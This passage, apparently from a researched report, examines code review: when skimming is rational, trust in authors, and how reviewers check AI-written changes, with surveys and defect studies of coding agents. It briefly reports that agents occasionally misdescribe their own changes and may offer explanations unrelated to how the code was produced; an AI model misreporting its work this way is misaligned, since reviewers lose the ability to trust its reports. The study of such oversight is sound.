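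Nor does an author have a single p for every kind of work. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) notes that reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses. The same colleague might introduce a serious defect in 2% of changes to web pages and in 10% of changes to code that several users run at once. Passing tests lower p as well. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a defect fell to 3.2% after a pass from the better tests and to 8.2% after a pass from the weaker ones, so only the better tests would justify skimming. (Defects that survive good tests may also be harder for a reviewer to see, which would change d and s.)

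The formula counts everyone's hours equally, but the reviewer spends the extra 1.5 hours while other people bear most of the loss. If the reviewer would lose only 10 of the 100 hours, careful reading saves the reviewer time on average only when p is above 37.5%. It can therefore be sensible for a reviewer to skim the work of an author with a 10% defect rate, even though this is bad for the team. The conflict is probably sharper for an unpaid referee, who loses almost nothing if a false result appears in print.

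### How skimming makes an author look reliable

Reviewers have to estimate from experience p, the share of an author's changes that contain a serious defect, and skimming distorts that experience. Suppose p is 5% and skimming catches 20% of these defects. A reviewer who skims every change will find a defect in only 1% of reviews (0.05 × 0.2) and has a 61% chance of finding none in fifty reviews. If careful reading catches 60% of the defects, that chance falls to 22%.

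| Author's true defect rate | Chance of finding nothing in fifty skimmed changes | Chance of finding nothing in fifty carefully read changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 61% | 22% |
| 10% | 36% | 5% |

Skimming fifty changes without finding a defect is some evidence that the author is reliable. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks the author is equally likely to have a defect rate of 2% or 10%. The average is 6%, which is high enough to warrant careful reading, but the reviewer is busy, skims fifty changes and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author's rate is 2% rises from 50% to 69%, and the average falls to about 4.5%, which is still high enough to warrant careful reading.

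If the reviewer forgets that those reviews were shallow and counts them as careful, the same record seems to raise the chance of a 2% rate to 92%. The average falls to 2.6%, and skimming looks justified. Colleagues can make this mistake more easily because they see fifty approvals and don't know how much reading went into each.

The reviewer may correct the estimate later because of defects that got through. In fifty changes, an author with a 5% defect rate introduces 2.5 serious defects on average, and skimming catches 0.5 of them. The other two will probably cause trouble eventually, but the reviewer's opinion changes only if someone traces the trouble back to the original change and tells the reviewer, who may have moved to another project by then. Referees are probably even less likely to hear about errors they missed.

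Something similar can happen in a laboratory. *Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025) quotes a senior scientist who discovered that John (a pseudonym), a junior colleague, had been making up data. After John's exciting first results, the scientist wrote, "I stopped reviewing his original data." The scientist took the results as a reason to stop checking the data, although checking was the obvious way to find out whether the results were real.

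### Complacency, rare defects and shared responsibility

The skimming described so far is deliberate, but reviewers may also pay less attention than they mean to. Psychologists have studied several ways this happens, mostly in other kinds of work.

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to monitor it less closely than they should, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that this occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. In a typical experiment, someone steers a simulated aircraft and manages its fuel by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges. The researchers count how many of the system's failures the person notices.

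The closest parallel in code review is the CI system. It usually works, and the reviewer has other code to write, so the conditions for complacency are present. The parallel with a trusted author is looser, because the person in the simulator could notice a failure by glancing at a gauge, whereas a reviewer has to understand the code to see that something is wrong. A referee has no system like CI to supervise, so complacency about automation explains little about traditional refereeing. A referee may become complacent about reliable authors in a similar way, but experiments with machines can't establish that.

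People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched mock X-ray images of baggage for target objects. When targets appeared less often, participants spent less time searching and missed a larger share of them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cover Story*. Some of these misses seem to come from answering too quickly, because people who get a chance to correct their last answer can catch their own mistakes.

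A later study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), used data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Thirty of the 78 kinds were this rare. *The ultra-rare-item effect* found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so a tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by a roughly constant amount.

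This may matter for code because some serious defects are very rare. A reviewer may see misleading names every day and a security hole once a year. But the players knew which items were illegal, while a reviewer often has to work out what counts as a defect. None of the experiments on code or manuscripts described so far varied how often defects occurred, so the size of the effect in reviews is unknown.

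If the effect carries over, reviewers catch a smaller share of defects in ordinary work than in the seeded-error experiments. Every change that Baum and colleagues used contained at least three defects, and every paper in the trial by Schroter and colleagues contained fourteen errors. A developer reviewing a reliable colleague's code may go weeks without seeing a serious defect. The values of d and s would then be lower for reliable authors, and the few defects they introduce would be more likely to get through.

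Referees get regular practice at finding weak methods and overstated conclusions because these are common in manuscripts. Invented data is presumably much rarer, and a referee may never knowingly have seen any.

Adding a second reviewer may not solve these problems, because people often do less when they believe that others will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had participants listen to what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Those who believed that others could hear it too were less likely to seek help.

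The effect could easily cancel the benefit of an extra reviewer. Suppose each person reads independently, with a 60% chance of catching a defect by careful reading and a 20% chance by skimming:

| Reviewers | Chance that at least one catches the defect |
|---|---|
| One careful reader | 60% |
| Two careful readers | 84% |
| Two skimmers | 36% |
| Four skimmers | 59% |

If adding a second reviewer leads both to skim, the team will catch fewer problems than one careful reader would. It would take four independent skimmers to do about as well as one careful reader, and four real skimmers would do worse because they tend to notice the same things.

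Whether reviewers behave this way is less clear. The participants in the seizure experiment were strangers in an emergency, whereas reviewers have time to think, and their names are attached to their approvals. But a reviewer can leave the difficult parts to a colleague without anyone noticing, and at least one developer observed by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues relied on others in this way. Most changes at Google have one reviewer, so responsibility for them can't spread among reviewers, but the author and reviewer may still count on each other. A referee who knows that the editor has asked two other people to review a manuscript may feel less pressure to check the statistics, although referees usually write their reports separately.

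One remedy is for reviewers to agree on who checks what. If one reviewer checks the discount calculation and another checks the database code, neither can assume that someone else has read their part.

### Is trust unavoidable?

Even a reviewer with perfect concentration would have to rely on other people. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that such reliance is often rational. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having examined the evidence. On Hardwig's account, they can have good reasons for the belief if they have good reasons to think that someone else does. A person who insisted on checking everything alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, because there is too much evidence for anyone to examine and much of it takes years of training to understand.

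Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then searched more than two million photographs for signs of certain short-lived particles. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was worked out.

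Hardwig writes that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". This is close to the cost formula, with importance as L and fishiness as a sign that p is high. But the formula multiplies p by L, so a large enough L can justify checking even when nothing looks wrong. A reviewer who checks payment code only when something seems fishy will therefore check too little.

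Hardwig's argument also justifies less skimming by reviewers than it might seem to. Hardwig's laymen defer to experts because they can't assess the evidence themselves, but a code reviewer usually can and only lacks the time. *Trust in Science*, Rolin's survey of the philosophical debate, describes Susann Wagenknecht's distinction between opaque and translucent dependence. A person's dependence on someone else is opaque if they lack the expertise to gather and analyse the evidence, and translucent if they have the expertise but didn't take part in the work. A reviewer's dependence on a colleague who writes code in a familiar language is mostly translucent. The reviewer can't check everything in twenty minutes, but can check any particular thing and ask the author about the rest. Similarly, Wagenknecht found that scientists rarely rely on trust alone with collaborators, but also ask questions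 and compare the answers with what they already know.

Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If a team merges a change because the reviewer approved it, and the reviewer approved it because the author is good, the chain ends with the author. The review has given the team no better reason to believe that the code works, apart from anything the reviewer noticed while skimming it. The reviewer's trust may have been reasonable, but colleagues who treat the approval as an independent check are counting the author's reliability twice.

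Machery disputes that scientists need to trust one another. Machery defines trusting someone as acting on the assumption that they will succeed, which in science means that they have good reasons for what they report. Relying on someone requires assuming only that they can succeed and are trying to. A baseball manager, for example, relies on the best hitters even though they fail more often than they succeed. A lost hiker may likewise follow an unsure stranger's directions and ask again when someone else comes along.

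Machery acknowledges that this is partly a dispute about words, but the hiker is a good model for a reviewer. A reviewer who relies on an author in this sense expects a competent attempt and keeps looking for evidence that it failed. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) keeps the word "trust" but reaches a compatible conclusion, that trust can give a person knowledge if they distinguish good sources from bad ones and withdraw trust when there is evidence that a source is wrong. A quick skim is therefore more useful if the reviewer slows down at an odd result, even when they respect the author.

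### What makes an author worth trusting

In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig asked what makes a person trustworthy as a source. Rolin's summary lists four requirements: honesty, competence in the subject, conscientiousness, and the ability to judge how good one's own reasons are. The last is easy to overlook in code review. An author who writes "I'm not sure this handles refunds" in the description tells the reviewer where to concentrate, while an equally skilled author who doesn't know which parts are doubtful leaves the reviewer to find them.

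A long record of sound work is good evidence of competence if someone read the work closely enough to notice mistakes. It is much weaker evidence of honesty, because someone who plans to deceive a project can do good work until the right moment. In 2024, a developer discovered malicious code in xz, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. The contributor responsible, who went by the name Jia Tan, had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers.

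Honesty may matter less if people have enough to lose by cheating. On what Rolin calls the self-interest account, a scientist can rely on colleagues because dishonest or careless work would end their careers. Hardwig doubted that this was enough and concluded that there are no "people-proof" institutions. As Kappel summarises the reasons, cheating may be discovered too rarely, and two researchers may not deal with each other often enough for one to punish the other. Rolin also describes an argument by Karen Frost-Arnold that peer review isn't designed to audit every stage of the research, and that heavy monitoring may backfire because some people stop trying to meet the expectations of those who distrust them. If so, careful reading has a drawback that isn't included in c, though a reviewer can presumably reduce it by reading everyone's code equally closely.

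Rolin thinks that character and incentives support each other, and this seems right for code review. Developers on the same team deal with each other every day, so they have more to lose by careless work than scientists who collaborate once. But an author has little to fear from a reviewer who catches one serious defect in five, so skimming weakens the author's incentive to be careful, which is part of what would make skimming reasonable.

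In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) drew on 16 interviews to identify four reasons developers feel answerable for the quality of their code: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code and reputation. One interviewee wanted to be safely above the bottom 20% in case the company cut that many developers. Others cared more about their own standards. One said that nobody would ask whether the code was clean, but felt accountable anyway because new developers would have to understand it.

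The researchers then held four mock reviews with 23 developers, who played roles such as junior developer or team lead. As the reviews went on, participants described responsibility as shared between author and reviewers. One said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author." A reviewer who feels this way has taken on some of L, which brings their interest closer to the team's. But sharing responsibility could also make each person feel only partly responsible, as in the experiments on diffusion.

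In the second half of each session, participants discussed ChatGPT's reviews of their own code. Several said nobody could hold the model accountable, and one said this would leave them as the only person responsible. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), a follow-up, also found that accountability shifted when a language model did the reviewing. Developers then answered mainly to their own standards, whereas accountability between colleagues worked like a social contract.

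Both results rest on participants' descriptions of their own motives, and most people want to sound conscientious, so neither shows that developers who feel accountable write better code or read it more closely. If the interviewee who cared about clean code was telling the truth, they will stay careful even when reviewers skim. But a developer who cares only about reputation could say the same thing in an interview, and a reviewer who skims will have trouble telling the two apart.

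## What does a reviewer lose when a model wrote the code?

When a familiar colleague writes a 400-line discount calculation, the reviewer knows that the colleague has a record, can say what the code is for, probably meant the tests to be fair, and will have to deal with the consequences if it breaks. If a coding agent wrote the code and the colleague only submitted it, the reviewer can infer much less from the colleague's name, even if the lines are identical.

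Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about how they review changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes, and nearly half had reviewed more than forty. The answers are self-reported and may differ from what respondents do when they have many changes to review and little time.

| What respondents said | Human-written change | AI-written change |
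|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Check difficult logic partly by trusting the author's reasoning (human) or the output if tests pass (AI) | 52.6% | 15.0% |
| Check it partly by asking for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Check it partly by running or inspecting tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
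| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If a doubt remains, approve and document it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If a doubt remains, block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

About 65% trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. The gap between 52.6% and 15.0% is hard to interpret because the two options were worded differently. Still, few respondents would trust AI output even if its tests passed.

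### The author's record

A human author's past changes help predict the next one because the same person, with much the same habits, writes them all. In the survey, 78% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust in a human-written change. For AI-written changes, 58% said the prompter's expertise influenced their initial trust, and only 32% said the tool's reputation did.

A model can have a track record too, but a reviewer can use it only if they know which model wrote the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The company's logs recorded who used the tools and how much, but not which model. Some tools leave even less evidence of their use. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found Cursor's configuration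 file in 28,909 projects in December 2024, but its search of the commits found no trace of Cursor.

A human author's record can also improve. A developer who learns that £100 orders should get the discount will probably remember, but a comment on a pull request doesn't normally change the model. The team can instead write the rule into an instruction file that the agent loads for each task. Khosravani and Mockus found instruction or settings files for Claude in 21,078 projects by April 2026. These files only help with mistakes that somebody has noticed and written down.

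Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, divided each project's experience with agents into four equal periods. The chance that a project would merge an agent's change stayed fairly stable across the four periods. Agents and their users may not have learned much from reviews, or people may have given the agents harder tasks over time, which would have offset any learning.

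### Intentions, explanations and tests

A reviewer who sees that the discount applies only above £100 can ask why. A human author might say that the shop wanted it that way, or realise that they misread the request. A prompter who pasted in the request and skimmed the result may know no more than the reviewer. The agent can also give a reason, but it may be a plausible one that played no part in producing the code. One respondent complained that with AI-generated code "there's no author intent to appeal to".

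The reviewer can still read the original request and, if somebody saved it, the transcript of the agent's session, which may be more reliable than a human author's memory. *Between the Commits* (2026) used transcripts from a codebase written entirely by Claude to find errors that Claude had corrected before saving its work, and that ordinary project history would therefore not have shown. It found them in 15 of 105 instances of code writing. Eight were in the tests, four were in the code itself, and three were failures to update the tests after a correct change.

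Reviewers normally assume that human authors believe their own descriptions and wrote tests they thought were fair. It isn't clear that reviewers can assume anything equivalent about an agent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes. If an agent misreads the task, its tests may also repeat the mistake, as in the discount example.

This helps explain why survey respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests of an AI-written change, but less likely to treat tests as sufficient for approval. Running a test is a good way to investigate a change, even for a reviewer who doubts that the test covers what matters.

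### Signs of haste

A human author in a hurry often leaves signs of it, such as misspelt names, leftover debugging lines or a missing test. A reviewer who notices them can slow down. AI-written code may look clean and idiomatic even when it is wrong, so a reviewer can tell less from its appearance about how much care went into it.

Rahman and colleagues asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve, which assumes that they are harder. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 agreed that they were. Among those 158, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented rules or earlier design decisions, and 29% mentioned code that looked right but might be wrong.

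Change size is one cue that doesn't depend on the author. It influenced initial trust for 58% of respondents when the change was AI-written and 45% when it was human-written. The number of commits may be another. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged agent changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't, and found the two groups almost the same at the time of merging. But within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A long series of commits may mean that the agent struggled or that the task was difficult.

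### A person who answers for faults

An agent has no job or reputation to lose. According to another study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, the agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. The reviewer therefore knows who is responsible, but that person may not understand what they submitted.

Survey respondents seemed to care about this difference. 29% said unclear ownership was a common reason to pause a review of AI-written changes, compared with 15% for human-written changes. When asked what they would most like to receive with a change, 34% wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-written code, compared with 16% for human-written code. About the same share wanted just a named maintainer for both (13% and 14%).

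Faults in agents' code do get repaired. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, of the pull requests that fixed a merged agent change, the same agent opened 70% and people opened 27%. The data don't show whether the person who prompted the original change asked for the repair or learned anything from it.

The survey may exaggerate the differences between the two kinds of review. Respondents knew the survey was about those differences, and always saw the question about human-written changes first. They may also have imagined larger or riskier changes when they thought of AI. But they didn't always give stricter answers for AI-written changes. They were about equally likely to pause either kind of review over missing or weak tests, and they chose about three ways of checking difficult logic in both cases.

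### How these losses could make reviews shallower

The survey respondents said they would check AI-written code more strictly, but other practitioners predict that reviews will become shallower. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a causal theory from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. A language model labelled the claims and attached supporting quotations, and the researchers then worked out the theory largely by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them, mostly of the form "more of A leads to more, or less, of B".

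Reviewers read less closely partly because agents let a team produce more code without adding reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. If a reviewer's time per change fell from twenty minutes to ten, careful reading at 220 lines an hour would cover 37 lines instead of 73. Agarwal and colleagues also propose that a heavy load makes reviewers less motivated, so they put in less effort. Spending more of the week reviewing to keep up may lower motivation further.

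The theory's second path starts with surface plausibility, meaning that the code looks clean and idiomatic. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", so that the reviewer reads less closely and misses more. A reviewer made sceptical by seeing an agent give different answers to the same request may instead read every line, which takes longer but should catch more.

When nobody can explain what a piece of code is for, the reviewer has to work out its purpose. This is tiring, so it lowers motivation and may lead to shallower reading. Even a fully attentive reviewer needs time to do it, and can't judge whether the code is correct without knowing what it is supposed to do.

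Agarwal and colleagues also describe a loop in which shallow reviewing weakens the skill needed for later reviews. Developers who skim learn less about subtle bugs and the codebase. They may also be writing less code, which gives them less practice in the skills that reviewing requires. The next change is then harder to assess, so they are more likely to skim it too.

Nobody has tested this theory as a whole. The 3,100 documents are not independent observations, because practitioners read and repeat one another, some of the writers sell review tools, and some of the text may be AI-generated. The researchers acknowledge that another team might have built a different theory from the same material. Some of the links are plausible on other grounds. For example, reviewers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues found a smaller share of defects in large changes. The loop is more speculative, and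 testing it would require following the same reviewers over a long period.

Agarwal and colleagues think that whether AI makes review worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organises its reviews. Their own data on GitHub reviews can support opposite conclusions.

### The case for trusting the model

The losses described so far come from comparing a model with a known and trusted colleague. But many human-written changes come from strangers or newcomers, whom the reviewer has no record of and may never hear from again. The reviewer could know a model better than they know these people.

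A model's record can also be much larger than a person's. Suppose a reviewer has carefully checked fifty of a colleague's changes and found serious defects in five. The colleague's true defect rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. If a model makes fifty such errors in 500 tasks, the plausible range narrows to about 8% to 13%. The systems in the study by Yu and colleagues were tested on about that many tasks, and few employers examine their staff on 500 tasks with a known standard for success. Testers can also repeat a task with slight changes on the same version of a model, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

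Everyone who uses the same version can contribute to its record. If one team discovers that a model often gets boundary cases wrong, thousands of others can look out for the mistake. By contrast, what a reviewer learns about a colleague rarely helps anyone outside the team. (The drawback is that if nobody notices the weakness, it may affect all of those teams.)

A model's good test record may be a poor guide to its next change, as METR's study of SWE-bench patches showed. The record also goes out of date quickly. A colleague may stay on a team for years, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February. A model's results also depend on its instructions and tools, so a record from one set-up may not apply to another.

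These objections are reasons to treat a model's record with care, but they don't show that its code is worse than code written by people. Showing that would require comparing defect rates.

### Does AI-written code have more defects?

Several studies published in 2026 compare AI-written and human-written changes in real projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in a merged change, and had human annotators and a language model check the matches. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human-written ones, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39.

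Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied the same five agents but counted reverts (undone changes) over 90 days. Khosravani and Mockus measured how often projects reverted individual commits by Claude Code and two open-source agents, Aider and OpenHands.

| Study and latest data | Outcome | Agent | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, June 2025 | Fixed within 30 days | All five | 3.68% | 2.34% |
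| Kraishan, July 2025 | Reverted within 90 days | Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| | | Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus, late 2025 | Commit reverted | Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| | | Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| | | OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

In Kraishan's study, the revert rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Codex had the lowest revert rate in that study but the highest rate of later fixes (5.5%) in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. These results seem to conflict, perhaps because maintainers prefer to repair Codex's changes rather than undo them.

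Kraishan's comparison also has two weaknesses. First, Kraishan identifies a revert by the wording of a later commit to the file that the pull request changed most, so the count may include reverts of other changes. This could help explain why the rates are so much higher than those of Khosravani and Mockus. Second, thousands of the Codex changes came from projects that contributed no human changes to the comparison.

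Khosravani and Mockus also examined bug fixes made by people. The previous commit to the same file came from Claude Code about a third as often as expected from its share of all commits (a ratio of 0.33). But this leaves out bugs that agents fixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people opened 27% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89% of the fixes to human changes. If the same shares applied here, correcting for them would raise the ratio to about 1.1, and Claude Code's apparent advantage would disappear.

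Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent changes in Python projects with the same number of human changes from the same projects and periods, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Automated code checkers also give mixed results. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found more problems in human-written Python code than in code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but fewer than in code from Qwen. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-written code was similar in structure to matched human code, but differences in security varied by programming language. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted 484,366 problems in about 302,600 AI-written commits,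 but 89% were "code smells", signs of poor design rather than outright errors.

The comparisons of fixes, reverts and bugs share two limitations. People choose which tasks to give an agent, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that they mostly choose repetitive, well-defined work such as documentation and dependency updates. The studies also follow code that projects had accepted, so they measure what remains after any checking by prompters and reviewers. If reviewers catch more errors in AI-written code, the agents' original error rate could be higher than these comparisons suggest.

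The evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI-written code is much worse than the average contributor's, or that it is better. The 1.62 odds ratio is the clearest sign of a disadvantage, but it comes from agents of early 2025. Even if it still held, authorship might matter less than what the code does. With the earlier illustrative figures, and counting every fix as a serious defect, careful reading would take 1.5 hours and save an average of 0.9 hours per human change and 1.5 hours per agent change. A change to payment code would still justify careful reading, whoever wrote it.

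### Trusting the model, the prompter or the process

A reviewer who says "I trust this change" might mean they trust the model, the person who prompted it, or the team's process, and the evidence for each is different.

Trusting a model means expecting that version of it to do this kind of task correctly. Evidence for this can come from tests of the version on similar tasks, or from its earlier changes to the same project. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that in most periods projects merged more than 80% of agents' changes for tasks such as documentation and build configuration, but often 60% or fewer of those that connected a program to a language model. Merge rates are only a rough guide, however. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that acceptance does not reliably reflect code quality.

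Trusting the prompter means expecting that they gave sound instructions, read the result and can explain it. This was the most common basis for trust specific to AI-written changes in the survey, but none of the defect studies tested whether changes from expert prompters have fewer defects. A prompter's past work may show that they can recognise a bad solution, but not that they read this one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents became more autonomous, so a careful programmer may not be an equally careful prompter.

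Trusting the process means expecting tests, reviewers and monitoring to catch what the model and the prompter missed. He and colleagues' study of one company provides some support for this. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labelled as AI-written, and the study period included the releases of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests, so reverts did not become a larger share. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Over the same period, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes and automated review expanded. But these measures miss many defects and service failures, and the results come from a single company with generous budgets for AI tools.

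Reviewers are part of the process too, so trusting the process can't justify skimming the code if the person who prompted the model is relying on them to find the mistake at £100.

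## Do reviewers look harder at AI-written code?

Reviewers say they do. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they need more evidence to approve an AI-written change than a human-written one. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* rated how willing they were to accept a change that had passed CI without asking for further explanation. For every type of change, more of them were stricter with the AI-written version than were more lenient. The gap was widest for refactoring, which tidies code without altering what it does, where 146 were stricter and 21 more lenient. (The AI question mentioned extra human explanation and always came second, so the true gap is probably smaller.)

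Records of real reviews, however, show that many AI-written changes on GitHub were merged with no recorded human review, and that people who reviewed such changes regularly came to approve more and comment less. The question is hard to answer partly because "looking harder" could mean reviewing more of the changes, reading each one for longer or finding more of the defects.

### Approval rises as reviewers gain experience

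In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents. (This is not the Yu who tested SWE-bench patches.) The 11,429 reviews came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and covered seven months of 2025 in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The researchers sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the earliest tenth with the latest tenth.

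| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because reviewers on GitHub can also comment without giving a verdict, and more than half of these reviews were only comments. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, but uses all the data. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

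The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This is mostly waiting time, and Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, a decline in attention after repeated uneventful exposure, as the explanation. The alternative is calibrated trust, in which reviewers had correctly learned that the agents were reliable. They favour habituation mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with calibrated trust would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before.

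This argument is weaker than it looks. People write fewer comments when there is less wrong with the code, however closely they read it. Calibrated trust can also justify reading less, because careful reading saves fewer hours when defects are rarer. Suppose reviewers approve every change in which they find no defect, and comment once on each defect they find:

| Per 100 changes | Defective | Share of defects caught | Approved | Comments | Defects merged |
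|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 60% | 94 | 6 | 4 |
| Better agent, same reading | 5 | 60% | 97 | 3 | 2 |
| Better agent, lighter reading | 5 | 40% | 98 | 2 | 3 |
| Same agent, lighter reading | 10 | 40% | 96 | 4 | 6 |

Approvals rise and comments fall in all three of the later cases. Only the last column distinguishes the two harmless cases from the harmful one, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, which is needed to fill it in. They also note that all four agents they analysed individually received updates during 2025.

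The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests. A pull request that gets two rounds of comments before it is approved has one approval in three reviews, while one that gets a single round has one in two. The rate could therefore rise because agents got their code right sooner, even if reviewers eventually approved exactly the same pull requests.

Yu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers were not just getting shorter changes. Reviewers were also not becoming more lenient with everyone. In these projects, their approval rate for agent-written changes rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while their rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. But if developers had begun handing their routine work to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would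 have been harder on average, which could explain both trends.

Reviewers who dealt with more than one agent became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin, by about nine or ten percentage points each. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed rather than that one agent improved, but all three agents may have improved over the same months, and the comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

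A statistical model also attributed the rise to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date. The two are hard to separate, since a person's fiftieth review always comes later than their tenth. And *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that people with more code review experience were about as strict with AI-written changes as people with less, although it measured experience of reviewing in general.

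Reviewers in this group became more approving, but the study can't establish why. The drop in comments is a reason to suspect that they read less closely.

### How many AI-written changes does a person review?

Yu and colleagues studied people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work, but many agent changes had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the same dataset and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 23%, and a person had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%.

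These figures say more about the projects than about how people treat AI-written code. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects for which they also had human-written pull requests, most of the difference between the two kinds of author disappeared:

| Pull requests in the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person visibly took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
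| Only people took part (share of those reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| People and AI both took part (share of those reviewed) | 34.3% | 21.9% |

By subtraction, about 74% of agent changes in the other projects had no recorded review. Some of those projects may have little review of any kind.

The clearest remaining difference is that people rarely reviewed agent changes without an AI also taking part. This may partly reflect how the comments were counted, since an agent's reply to a person's comment on its change can turn a human-only review into a mixed one. People took part about equally often in reviews of agent-written and human-written changes, but not always to evaluate the code. On agent changes, 26% of people's comments gave instructions to an AI system, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

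Duma and colleagues counted silent approvals as no review, so the true share of unreviewed changes was lower than 61%. It has probably fallen since then, too. Agarwal and colleagues traced the full pull request history, up to February 2026, of 2,860 GitHub projects with both agent and human contributions. In May 2025, more than half of the merged agent changes had no human review. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes, which had stayed steady. The median time to merge an agent change also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while for human-written changes it rose from about five hours to eight.

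Projects seem to have skipped reviews selectively. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14% across types. Leaving tests unreviewed can be risky even though users never run them, because a mistaken test can protect a mistake in the code, as in the discount example.

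### Does the prompter count as a reviewer?

Much of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found depends on who counts as a reviewer. They sorted merged pull requests by the people who took part in the discussion, and averaged the results across projects and over the whole period:

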